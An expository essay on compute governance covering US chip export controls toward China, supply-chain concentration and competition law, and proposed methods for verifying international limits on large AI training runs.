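The US government has instead imposed compulsory checks through export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed certain chip sales to China only if the recipient used "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. A separate draft rule would have tied export licences to a buyer's planned computing capacity, with its own category for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, Tom's Hardware reported. The government withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's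 *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The rule now in force that comes closest to a compute-based customer check dates from 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in the government's own unit of chip performance, is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together the compute of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's compute between its own sites. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

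## Chip supply chains, export controls and competition law

The November 2026 rule can apply to a data centre in Malaysia because almost every advanced chip depends on American designs, software or machinery. In 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET argued that the United States and its allies should use this dependence to limit what China can do with computing power. Two and a half years later, the US government restricted sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China, going much further on chips than CSET had proposed. Such controls are possible because so few companies are involved, and competition lawyers ask whether those companies have too much power.

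### From a design to a data centre

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, put the number of steps in producing advanced chips at more than 1,000. The main stages are:

- Design. Engineers lay out the circuits using electronic design automation (EDA) software, and often license ready-made parts of the design from companies such as Britain's Arm. Nvidia and AMD design chips but do not manufacture them.
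- Equipment. Specialist companies build the machines that go into chip factories, known as fabs.
- Fabrication. A fab prints the circuits onto wafers of silicon. Fabs that do this for other companies are called foundries.
- Assembly, testing and packaging. Workers and machines cut up the wafers, test the chips and put them in protective cases with electrical connections.
- Cloud computing. Companies install the chips in data centres and rent them out.

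Photolithography, which prints the circuits, is the most difficult stage to copy. A machine called a scanner shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The best scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Their mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest flaw would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high. The next best, immersion scanners, use deep ultraviolet light and come from ASML and Nikon of Japan.

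The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or node, by a length in nanometres (nm), and each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted the companies that could manufacture at each node or planned to. They found 94 at 180 nm (the standard in 1999), 26 at 45 nm, and three at 5 nm: Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. A factory for the most advanced chips cost more than $10 billion, of which equipment could account for 80%, and few companies could sell enough chips to recover that cost.

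TSMC has since pulled further ahead. Its share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include all chips that foundries make, so TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher.

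Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua collected figures for memory and cloud computing in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022).

| Product or service | Main suppliers | Combined share | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | American companies | 96% | 2021 |
| Chipmaking equipment | Companies in the US, Japan and the Netherlands | over 90% | 2020 |
| EUV scanners | ASML | 100% | 2022 |
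| Foundry services | TSMC | 72.5% | 2026 |
| DRAM (working memory) | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | 93% | 2022 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% | 2022 |

No single country controls every stage of the chip supply chain. The United States leads in design and software but cannot make an EUV scanner, and in 2021 it had no foundry more advanced than 12 nm. Any plan to restrict chips therefore needed either help from allies or a way to make their companies comply.

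### Controlling the tools

CSET's proposal had two parts, one about the machines that make chips and one about the chips themselves. The argument for controlling the machines went as follows:

1. China's fabs run on imported equipment. Chinese companies made only about 2% of the world's supply.
2. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop selling it, China cannot build advanced fabs, and the ones it has will wear out.
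3. The world will want as many chips as before, so companies will build the missing fabs elsewhere and buy the equipment for them.
4. China will go on importing its best chips, and the exporting countries can decide who in China gets them.

Khan and Flynn estimated that if China lost all its chipmaking capacity at 45 nm and below, its share of world capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. Adjusted for chip quality, its share would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

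The third step matters to the equipment makers because China provided 29% of Applied Materials' revenue and 15% of ASML's. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that if the company could not sell to one country, it would sell to another. Khan still expected short-term losses and proposed government research funding to cover them, partly to persuade allies to join.

His 2021 paper compared several thresholds for controls on chipmaking equipment. A control at 28 nm, for example, would deny China the equipment to make chips at 28 nm and below. China would be left making older chips, which cost far more to buy and run for the same work.

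| Control applies at or below | Cost of using the chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment market affected in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | under 2 times | none |

Khan thought a limit at 28 nm or 16 nm would work best over time. China already had plenty of equipment for 45 nm chips, while a limit at 5 nm would do it little harm. He suggested starting with scanners, since each type suits a narrow range of nodes and only the Netherlands and Japan would have to agree. If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could restrict other machines, such as those that etch or inspect wafers. Restricting everything would be more complicated, but it would guard against China putting all its subsidies into developing scanners and importing the rest.

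If all this failed, he would consider restricting design software. This was a distant second choice, because restrictions might hurt American software companies and Chinese firms could pirate the programs.

Equipment is also hard to smuggle. The machines fill rooms and break easily, and their makers usually help install them. Khan knew of no case in which a Chinese company had diverted one to a different fab. Chips are small enough to hide in ordinary freight, which makes the second half of CSET's plan much harder to enforce.

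### Controlling the chips

Once China depended on imported chips, CSET wanted exporters to refuse sales to the Chinese state and military, supercomputing centres, companies that worked with the military, and human rights violators. Exporters would also refuse sales for purposes such as designing nuclear weapons or running mass surveillance. Other Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they liked.

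This was partly to avoid harming ordinary people, but Khan also had a commercial reason. China's government gave its chip industry about $15 billion a year, while private Chinese customers spent hundreds of billions on American and allied chips. If those customers spent $200 billion and a ban moved a tenth of that to Chinese suppliers, the suppliers would gain $20 billion a year, more than they received in subsidies. A broad ban on chips could therefore undo some of the effect of a ban on tools.

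For AI, Khan proposed that sellers report who bought advanced chips, and which types and how many they bought. Governments could then block sales to buyers who were developing AI dangerously or for military use. This is the part of his paper closest to the other early compute proposals, since it would have used chip sales to monitor AI development.

If allies would not cooperate, the United States could use its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 the government used a version of the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Foreign fabs that used American equipment needed a licence to make chips for Huawei, and TSMC complied. Khan thought this approach was effective but preferred agreements with allies, because they resent having American law imposed on their companies.

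### Anderljung's objections

Anderljung accepted in the 2021 list he compiled with Carlier that China's dependence on foreign chips could be useful, because countries that rely on each other have more to lose from a conflict and a supply chain with few companies is easier to monitor. He therefore wanted the United States to use its advantage sparingly, at least at first.

He doubted that it would. Many American politicians believed that China's civilian companies and its military were closely connected, so they would find it hard to restrict only military users. If Chinese companies feared losing access to all advanced chips, China would have to invest heavily in making its own. The world might end up with two separate chip industries, and other countries would know less about what China was doing with AI.

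Anderljung also worried that controls would raise tensions. He guessed that a country reacts more strongly the more important it thinks a product is to its security, and asked whether China underestimated the importance of advanced chips. If it did, a ban would alert it to their importance. On extending export controls to cloud computing, Anderljung and Carlier warned against "steeping compute governance too much in national security terms", which could undermine later efforts at global governance. A country that sees compute rules mainly as a way to hold it back has little reason to accept inspections under a treaty.

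CSET's papers answer some of this. China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips and planned to spend $150 billion over ten years, so controls would make an existing ambition harder to achieve. CSET expected China to need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV scanners. Continued civilian sales would reduce demand for Chinese substitutes. Khan also suggested offering to relax the strictest controls if China ended its subsidies. Others argued that the United States would restrict exports to China anyway, so controls on chips would add little to the tension.

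These answers work well for chipmaking machines, because demand for EUV scanners does not make them much easier to build, but they are weaker for chips. Khan's example of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, shows why. After China briefly restricted exports in 2010, other countries reopened or developed mines, and by 2018 China's share of mining had fallen from 97% to 71%. He used the example to reassure Americans about Chinese retaliation, but it applies equally to American restrictions on chips.

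The disagreement was partly about whether a government could show restraint in using export controls. Anderljung conceded that the United States had done so during the Cold War, when it allowed some supercomputer exports to the Soviet Union.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new export controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and expertise. The controls resemble CSET's proposals on equipment but differ sharply from them on chips.

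| Subject | CSET's proposals | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for Chinese fabs | Refuse licences below a chosen node, ideally 28 nm or 16 nm | Presume refusal for Chinese-owned fabs making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, with separate limits for memory |
| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt existing ones that obey chip controls | Decide each licence case by case |
| Advanced chips | Refuse military, state, supercomputing and abusive users; sell to others | Require a licence for any customer in China above set performance limits |
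| Supercomputers | Refuse chips to supercomputing centres | Require a licence for items going to large supercomputers |
| Chips made abroad | Agree controls with allies; use the foreign direct product rule as a last resort | Apply the foreign direct product rule from the start |
| Expertise | Restrict technical data and repairs | Require licences for Americans who support advanced Chinese fabs |
| Allies | Act together | Act first and negotiate afterwards |
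| Cloud computing | Vet and license large purchases | Leave it out |

CSET's plan and the rules differed most in who could buy a chip. The plan would have let a Chinese online shop buy Nvidia's best AI chips unless it had military or similar ties, while the rules required a licence because the shop was in China. This was the broad restriction that Anderljung had feared and Khan had advised against. The US government argued that China diverted civilian technology into military and surveillance programmes. If that is right, a list of forbidden customers is easy to get round, because a buyer who isn't on it can pass the chips on.

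The United States acted before its allies did. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own limits on lithography equipment in 2023, and Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile Dutch and Japanese machines. *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the allied response as piecemeal. It also quotes an observer who said American officials were handing out licences "like they're candy".

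### Four years of revisions

Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by designing slightly weaker chips for China. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to cover these chips. The new rules required a licence to supply them anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS also told foundries to look for signs that a customer was ordering a restricted design, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

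In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide and covered some model weights as well as chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). This left some doubt about which older requirements still applied. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

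Meanwhile, the January 2026 rule had made some sales to China possible again. It requires buyers to check their customers and also sets conditions for the seller. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment to confirm what the chips can do. The seller also has to name remote users in China and several other countries, according to the Federal Register.

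This is closer to what CSET proposed in 2020, because military users are still barred from buying while some civilian companies are allowed to. But CSET's plan did not cap civilian sales. The new policy may not last. In early December 2026 Congress was moving to ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, one of Nvidia's newer generations.

### What the controls have achieved and cost

The clearest success is in lithography. The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from shipping EUV scanners to China in 2019, and Khan expected this to hold Chinese fabs at about 7 nm. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip that SMIC had reportedly made with older ASML scanners and American tools. This was consistent with Khan's prediction, though many people took the phone as evidence that the controls had failed. Burn Lin, a former vice-president of TSMC, thought SMIC could get to 5 nm with the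 same equipment, though its costs would probably be higher and more of its chips faulty.

Khan and Flynn's larger prediction, that China would lose most of its advanced capacity, has not come true. They assumed that allies would refuse to sell immersion scanners as well, but China bought many of these before the restrictions began. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, to more than $3 billion, according to Evertiq, and its market share is now close to Samsung's. This shows that China's chip industry as a whole is growing, but it is poor evidence about AI, because much of the revenue may come from older kinds of chip that the controls are not meant to stop.

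Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. If smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute in China, China's share is probably between 7% and 8%. Even that is small for the world's second-largest economy. Export controls are probably one cause, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and nobody can observe how much China would have bought without the controls.

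Export controls cost American companies sales, which leaves them with less to spend on research. China has also retaliated. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory company, and began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips. Khan had considered a gallium restriction only a moderate risk, since most chips use silicon, and had thought drastic action unlikely.

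In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths, but suspended them after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. In return, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The rule had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they held at least a half share. Without it, a blacklisted company could more easily buy through a subsidiary. China had therefore used a chokepoint of its own to weaken American export controls. Khan had warned in 2021 that China might restrict rare earths in response to chip controls, and noted that it processed virtually all of the world's mined supply, including ore from the United States.

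Anderljung's prediction about Chinese investment is harder to judge. CSIS found that China put more money into chips after the controls, including $1.8 billion in direct subsidies to 190 listed companies in 2022 and larger sums through state investment funds. But China was already spending heavily before the controls. They have probably given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers, because even those that prefer Nvidia's chips cannot count on getting them next year.

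### Closing the cloud gap

Khan and Anderljung both pointed out in 2021 that a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one abroad. Khan described a Chinese buyer that sets up a shell company in the United States and rents from an American cloud provider without revealing its identity. Since no chip crosses a border, export controls do not apply. He proposed that providers check the identity and plans of anyone making a very large purchase, and that the customer need a licence to rent any chips it would need a licence to import. He was not sure which law could achieve this.

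Anderljung suggested that countries could interpret their existing chip controls to cover cloud use, but doubted that the law would always allow it. The first American attempts to control cloud use were indirect. In guidance issued with the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the US government told cloud companies to ask in some cases whether a customer planned to export the model it was training, and to apply for a licence if necessary, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The guidance did not address customers who only wanted to use the chips.

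The rule of 19 November 2026 avoids the legal problem by regulating the chips in the data centre instead of the rental. It can bind data centres as well as exporters. If an overseas data centre starts providing a significant volume of compute to Chinese companies after receiving the chips, its owner or operator must obtain a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster noted that a foreign company cannot avoid the rule by building the American chips into its own product.

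The threshold, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, still allows a fair amount of AI training. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year:

760 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

That is about 30 times the training compute of GPT-3, but only a fiftieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres and use them for experiments or for running finished models. It could not easily combine them for one large training run, because data centres that share work over a network count as one.

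The rule deliberately exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. The reason for the exemption is that some Chinese uses of AI chips pose little threat, much as CSET had argued. But recommender systems run on the same kinds of chip as other AI, so somebody has to check that a customer is not using the chips for something else. The rule also apparently doesn't cover Khan's original example, because it applies to data centres overseas and the shell company in his example rented from one in the United States.

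BIS tightened controls on physical exports at the same time. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. The controls now also cover chip packaging, which Khan had treated as low-value work with little risk. Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from certain designers does not need a licence.

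This is very different from the cooperative system Anderljung hoped for. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for AI, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Export law now covers cloud computing in exactly the national security terms Anderljung warned against. But he may have been wrong about the consequences, because China could have refused to join a global system anyway.

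### The case for competition law

A supply chain with very few companies makes export controls possible, but it also lets those companies charge high prices or shut out rivals. In August 2022 Hua and Belfield, a lead author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, argued that competition authorities had paid too little attention to compute. Recent cases against large technology companies had mostly concerned data, online platforms and advertising.

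The usual argument for governing compute was applied to market power, with the added claim that remedies would be easier for compute than for data or talent. Authorities can order a company to sell a data centre or let competitors use it, whereas employees transferred to another company may resign, and sharing data may break privacy law.

Belfield and Hua saw four areas of competition law that might apply:

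- Mergers. Authorities can block a deal that would reduce competition. Nvidia tried to buy Arm, for example, which licenses designs to many of Nvidia's rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up two months later.
- Abuse of dominance. A company with a strong position may not use certain methods to protect it. The FTC was investigating Amazon's cloud division in 2022, and Belfield and Hua expected it to ask whether Amazon rewarded customers for buying only from it, tied products together or favoured its own.
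- Collusion. Competitors may not agree to raise prices, limit production or keep out new companies.
- State aid. European law restricts subsidies that distort competition. Under the European Chips Act, proposed in 2022, governments could for the first time cover the funding gap for a chip factory, provided the aid was necessary, appropriate and proportionate.

Of these, collusion is the most awkward for the other early proposals. The 2020 report had called for companies to work together on security features for AI chips. The leading chip makers might agree to require a particular secure enclave in every AI chip, and cloud companies might agree to buy nothing else. If the standard depends on patents that the leading companies own, or costs $10 million to implement, a small company may be unable to enter the market. Such an agreement could break the law even if it made chips more secure.

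Belfield and Hua thought that companies could avoid this with a well-designed agreement. An open standard that any company could adopt on fair terms, or a standard set by a government after consultation, would be much less risky. The same concern applies to the location checks that Nvidia plans to require. If regulators accepted only Nvidia's software as proof of a chip's location, Nvidia's competitors would be at a disadvantage.

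### Measuring the market for chips

Belfield and Hua listed Intel with 62% of graphics chips, Nvidia with 20% and AMD with 18%, but these figures do not describe the AI market. PC Gamer's *Nvidia increased GPU shipments this quarter while AMD and Intel both down* (2021) reported the same numbers from Jon Peddie Research's count for the third quarter of 2021. That count covers graphics for personal computers, including the simple graphics built into ordinary Intel processors, which almost nobody uses to train large AI models.

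In the same quarter, Nvidia had 83% of the market for discrete graphics chips, which are separate from the main processor, and AMD had 17% (Dow, 2021, *GPU shipments increase year-over-year in Q3*). These shares are a better guide to who could make AI chips, but they still cover chips for personal computers, not data centres.

Which company appears dominant depends on how the market is defined. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. It runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly, and American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

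| Market | Calculation | Index | Largest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PC graphics, 2021 | 62² + 20² + 18² | 4,568 | Intel |
| Discrete PC graphics, 2021 | 83² + 17² | 7,178 | Nvidia |
| Foundries, mid-2026, top three only | 72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² | about 5,320 | TSMC |

All three markets are highly concentrated, so Belfield and Hua's general point still holds after the correction. But an authority that relied on their graphics figures would have investigated Intel and overlooked Nvidia.

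### Antitrust action since 2022

Competition authorities have since taken more interest in compute. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff raised concerns that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could affect access to computing power and make it harder for developers to switch providers. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in cloud computing was not working well, and recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft further under new powers.

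Competition law can be a convenient way for a government to retaliate against export controls. In 2023, China stopped Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chipmaker, by withholding approval. In December 2024, China's market regulator began investigating Nvidia over conditions the regulator had set when Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox. In September 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's competition law. The case may have legal merit, but it began a week after the United States tightened its chip controls again.

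Competition policy and compute governance also conflict in one respect. If authorities created ten rivals to ASML or TSMC, chips would probably be cheaper and supplies more reliable, but a government would need the cooperation of many more companies and countries to restrict those supplies. Some competition remedies avoid this conflict. For instance, an authority can stop a cloud company from favouring its own AI models without increasing the number of companies a regulator has to watch.

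## Checking compliance with international agreements

The United States can enforce its export controls with fines and refused licences, but nobody has that kind of power over a state that breaks a treaty. In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues explained that states rely mostly on reciprocity, because a country that builds a banned weapon can expect its rivals to build one too. The parties to a treaty have to detect violations themselves and respond with sanctions, weapons of their own or military force.

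Fear of secret cheating can wreck an agreement that every party would prefer to keep. If the United States and China agreed to stop training AI models above a certain size, each would want evidence that the other had stopped. Without it, either government might assume the worst and start a secret programme of its own to avoid falling behind.

### Four conditions for arms control

Drawing on earlier studies of weapons bans, Brundage and colleagues wrote that arms control is more likely to succeed when:

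- there are clear lines between what an agreement allows and what it forbids;
- the weapon seems more horrible than it is militarily useful;
- states can tell whether others are complying, through formal inspections or in some other way;
- the agreement needs only a few states to work.

They were thinking mainly of autonomous weapons, which countries had been discussing at the United Nations since 2014. They thought a broad ban on military AI was unlikely to succeed, but that states might agree to ban particular uses.

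A limit on the compute used to train a model meets two of the conditions fairly well. A FLOP threshold is a clearer line than "no AI weapons", although a treaty would have to settle how to count fine-tuning and failed experiments. Few states would need to join at first, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and China is the main rival, but more would have to join as training gets cheaper. The limit does badly on usefulness and horror, because large models are valuable to companies and armed forces, and no AI system has yet done anything comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima.

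The 2020 report suggested several measures that might help states check compliance, including counting and inspecting chips, tracking the parts that go into robots, and limiting features such as a weapon's range or payload, but it offered no working scheme.

### The Baruch Plan and a broader study of arms control

In June 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union proposed its own plan a few days later, and the negotiations had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies. They found that radical proposals can quickly win serious support, even from sceptics, but that the support may be fragile or cynical. The American administration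 had given up hope of international control by about the time it presented the plan, and better inspection methods would not have solved that problem.

None of the study's nine lessons concerns compute. Zaidi and Dafoe thought nuclear technology was easier to verify than AI, since other countries can detect a bomb test or see a missile deployment for themselves. They also thought the nuclear supply chain was easier to control without much disruption to industry. Three months later Anderljung, whom they had thanked for his help, made his more hopeful case for compute.

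*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, dealt with compute directly but briefly. It listed restricting compute as one of four ways to check an agreement on military AI, along with inspecting software, limiting the visible features of weapons, and regulating how they behave. Paul Scharre had also contributed to the 2020 report.

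They wrote that states might restrict specialised AI chips if the banned capability required those chips and states could control them. States might also restrict large-scale computing if they could observe or track it. They cited the American action against Huawei as evidence that chip supplies have useful chokepoints. But they did not know how long developers would keep buying more compute, whether better algorithms would reduce the need for it, or whether chip production would become more or less concentrated. They did not propose a FLOP limit or an inspection procedure.

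Two other points from Scharre and Lamberth matter more for later designs. The first is that an inspector who approves a piece of software learns little about what will run later, because a state can update its software as soon as the inspector leaves, far more quickly than it can build missiles. The second is that continuous monitoring, or functions built into hardware, might eventually solve this problem.

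They also warned against writing technical details into rules for new technologies. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Rules about a weapon's purpose have a better record. A limit in FLOP is a technical detail of the kind they advised against.

### Shavit's design for monitoring training

The first detailed design for checking limits on training came in March 2023, from Yonadav Shavit of Harvard. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named his paper after a language model that DeepMind had built the year before. He assumed that a developer might break the rules if it could still appear to comply. An inspector, working for a government or an international body, tries to catch it without seeing its trade secrets. The design works as follows:

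1. Governments monitor the factories that make advanced chips and follow each chip to its owner. A shared directory lists who owns every chip.
2. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses its work and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The chip computes a hash of it and either keeps the hash or sends it to a server the inspector trusts.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data in order, the settings and copies of the full weights from various stages. It gives the inspector only hashes of these at first.
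4. The inspector picks chips at random from the directory and examines them, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. This involves checking serial numbers, reading the stored hashes and looking for signs of tampering.
5. The developer loads the real transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats short stretches of the training and checks that they lead to roughly the same weights.
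6. If the transcript holds up, programs on the cluster check it against the rules. They might add up the training compute, search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model.

The snapshots must be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights beforehand. They are useful as evidence because a set of weights depends on the exact data and settings that produced it. The snapshots partly address the worry about software updates, since an inspector can use them to learn what a chip was doing weeks earlier.

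### How many chips to inspect

An inspector needs to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. If each randomly chosen chip has a probability *q* of holding one, the number of inspections *n* needed for a probability *p* of success is:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10^25 FLOP at top speed. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of having taken at least one in the past 30 days. The chance *q* that a randomly chosen chip is one of the 314 and has a snapshot from that period is therefore 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.003. For a 90% chance of catching the company, the inspector has to examine 771 chips over the year, about 64 a month.

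Shavit did the calculation for training runs of several sizes:

| Compute in the run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year if one owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Large training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. He estimated that an agency would need about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, to find runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. He assumed there would be 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The world now has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so by his method about 156 inspectors would be enough. Enforcing a limit at the level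 of GPT-3 would take nearly 5,000 inspectors.

These numbers apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation. They also hold only if every other part of the system works, and Shavit acknowledged that some parts did not exist yet. Researchers had already found ways to fool the best-known methods for checking a transcript, and a government might spend more on faking one than it had spent on the training. There was also no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until there was, owners would have to exempt some of their chips, and the inspector could vouch only for the rest.

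Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. If a developer completed a forbidden run, the system could not stop people from copying the model.

### What nuclear inspections suggest

In a companion study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether states had ever accepted anything so intrusive. Under treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and watch the sites that hold it. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in some of their treaties, telling each other where their nuclear weapons were and allowing inspections. To verify test bans, about 300 sensor stations monitor for explosions and sample the air.

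Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, and every known attempt at a serious violation was discovered. This is encouraging, but the attempts were few, and undetected violations would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did worse. For years, IAEA inspectors concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, states gave the agency stronger powers.

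Baker concluded that, with the right preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those states had already managed with nuclear weapons. He roughly estimated that inspections would cost about as much as those for nuclear non-proliferation, or less. The preparation would be considerable, because engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up a limited system early so that they could expand it in a crisis. Nuclear inspectors had also started small, with research reactors. Baker acknowledged that states would probably accept less expense and intrusion for AI while they gave it a lower priority than nuclear weapons.

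### What states could check now

Two years later Baker, by then at the RAND Corporation, returned to the subject with co-authors including Brundage and Heim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) described six largely separate ways to check projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has done | Some features are common, but states would need designs that rivals can examine, and might have to replace insecure chips |
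| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between them matches the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing clusters, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Engineers could add these too, but need better models of power use and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Ready, if staff are willing to speak |
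| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a developer's account | Ready, but people may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites, purchases and communications | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues thought each verification method could eventually provide strong evidence by itself, but they expected states to be able to evade the technical methods until there had been substantial research. States could therefore start with methods that rely on people, much as they do in other areas of arms control.

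Some of this research has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for a gateway that would record an AI cluster's traffic for later checks. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of their calculations. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most, while frontier training runs use more than 100,000. Amodo has a commercial interest, but it describes the work modestly. A start-up called Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

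Checking that chips are switched off is much easier than checking what they are computing. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and confirm that it has no power. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, pointed out that a complete shutdown could also stop very valuable work that the agreement allows. They also considered exempting data centres too small for a large training run, which would spare inspectors a lot of work. Better methods of training a model across many sites would undermine that exemption.

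### Hidden data centres

These checks on declared chips are worth little if a state also has a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements and found that they focused mostly on chips already under supervision. They thought inspectors could probably keep control of those chips and of newly made ones, since few factories produce them, but that finding existing chips that an owner wants to hide would be much harder.

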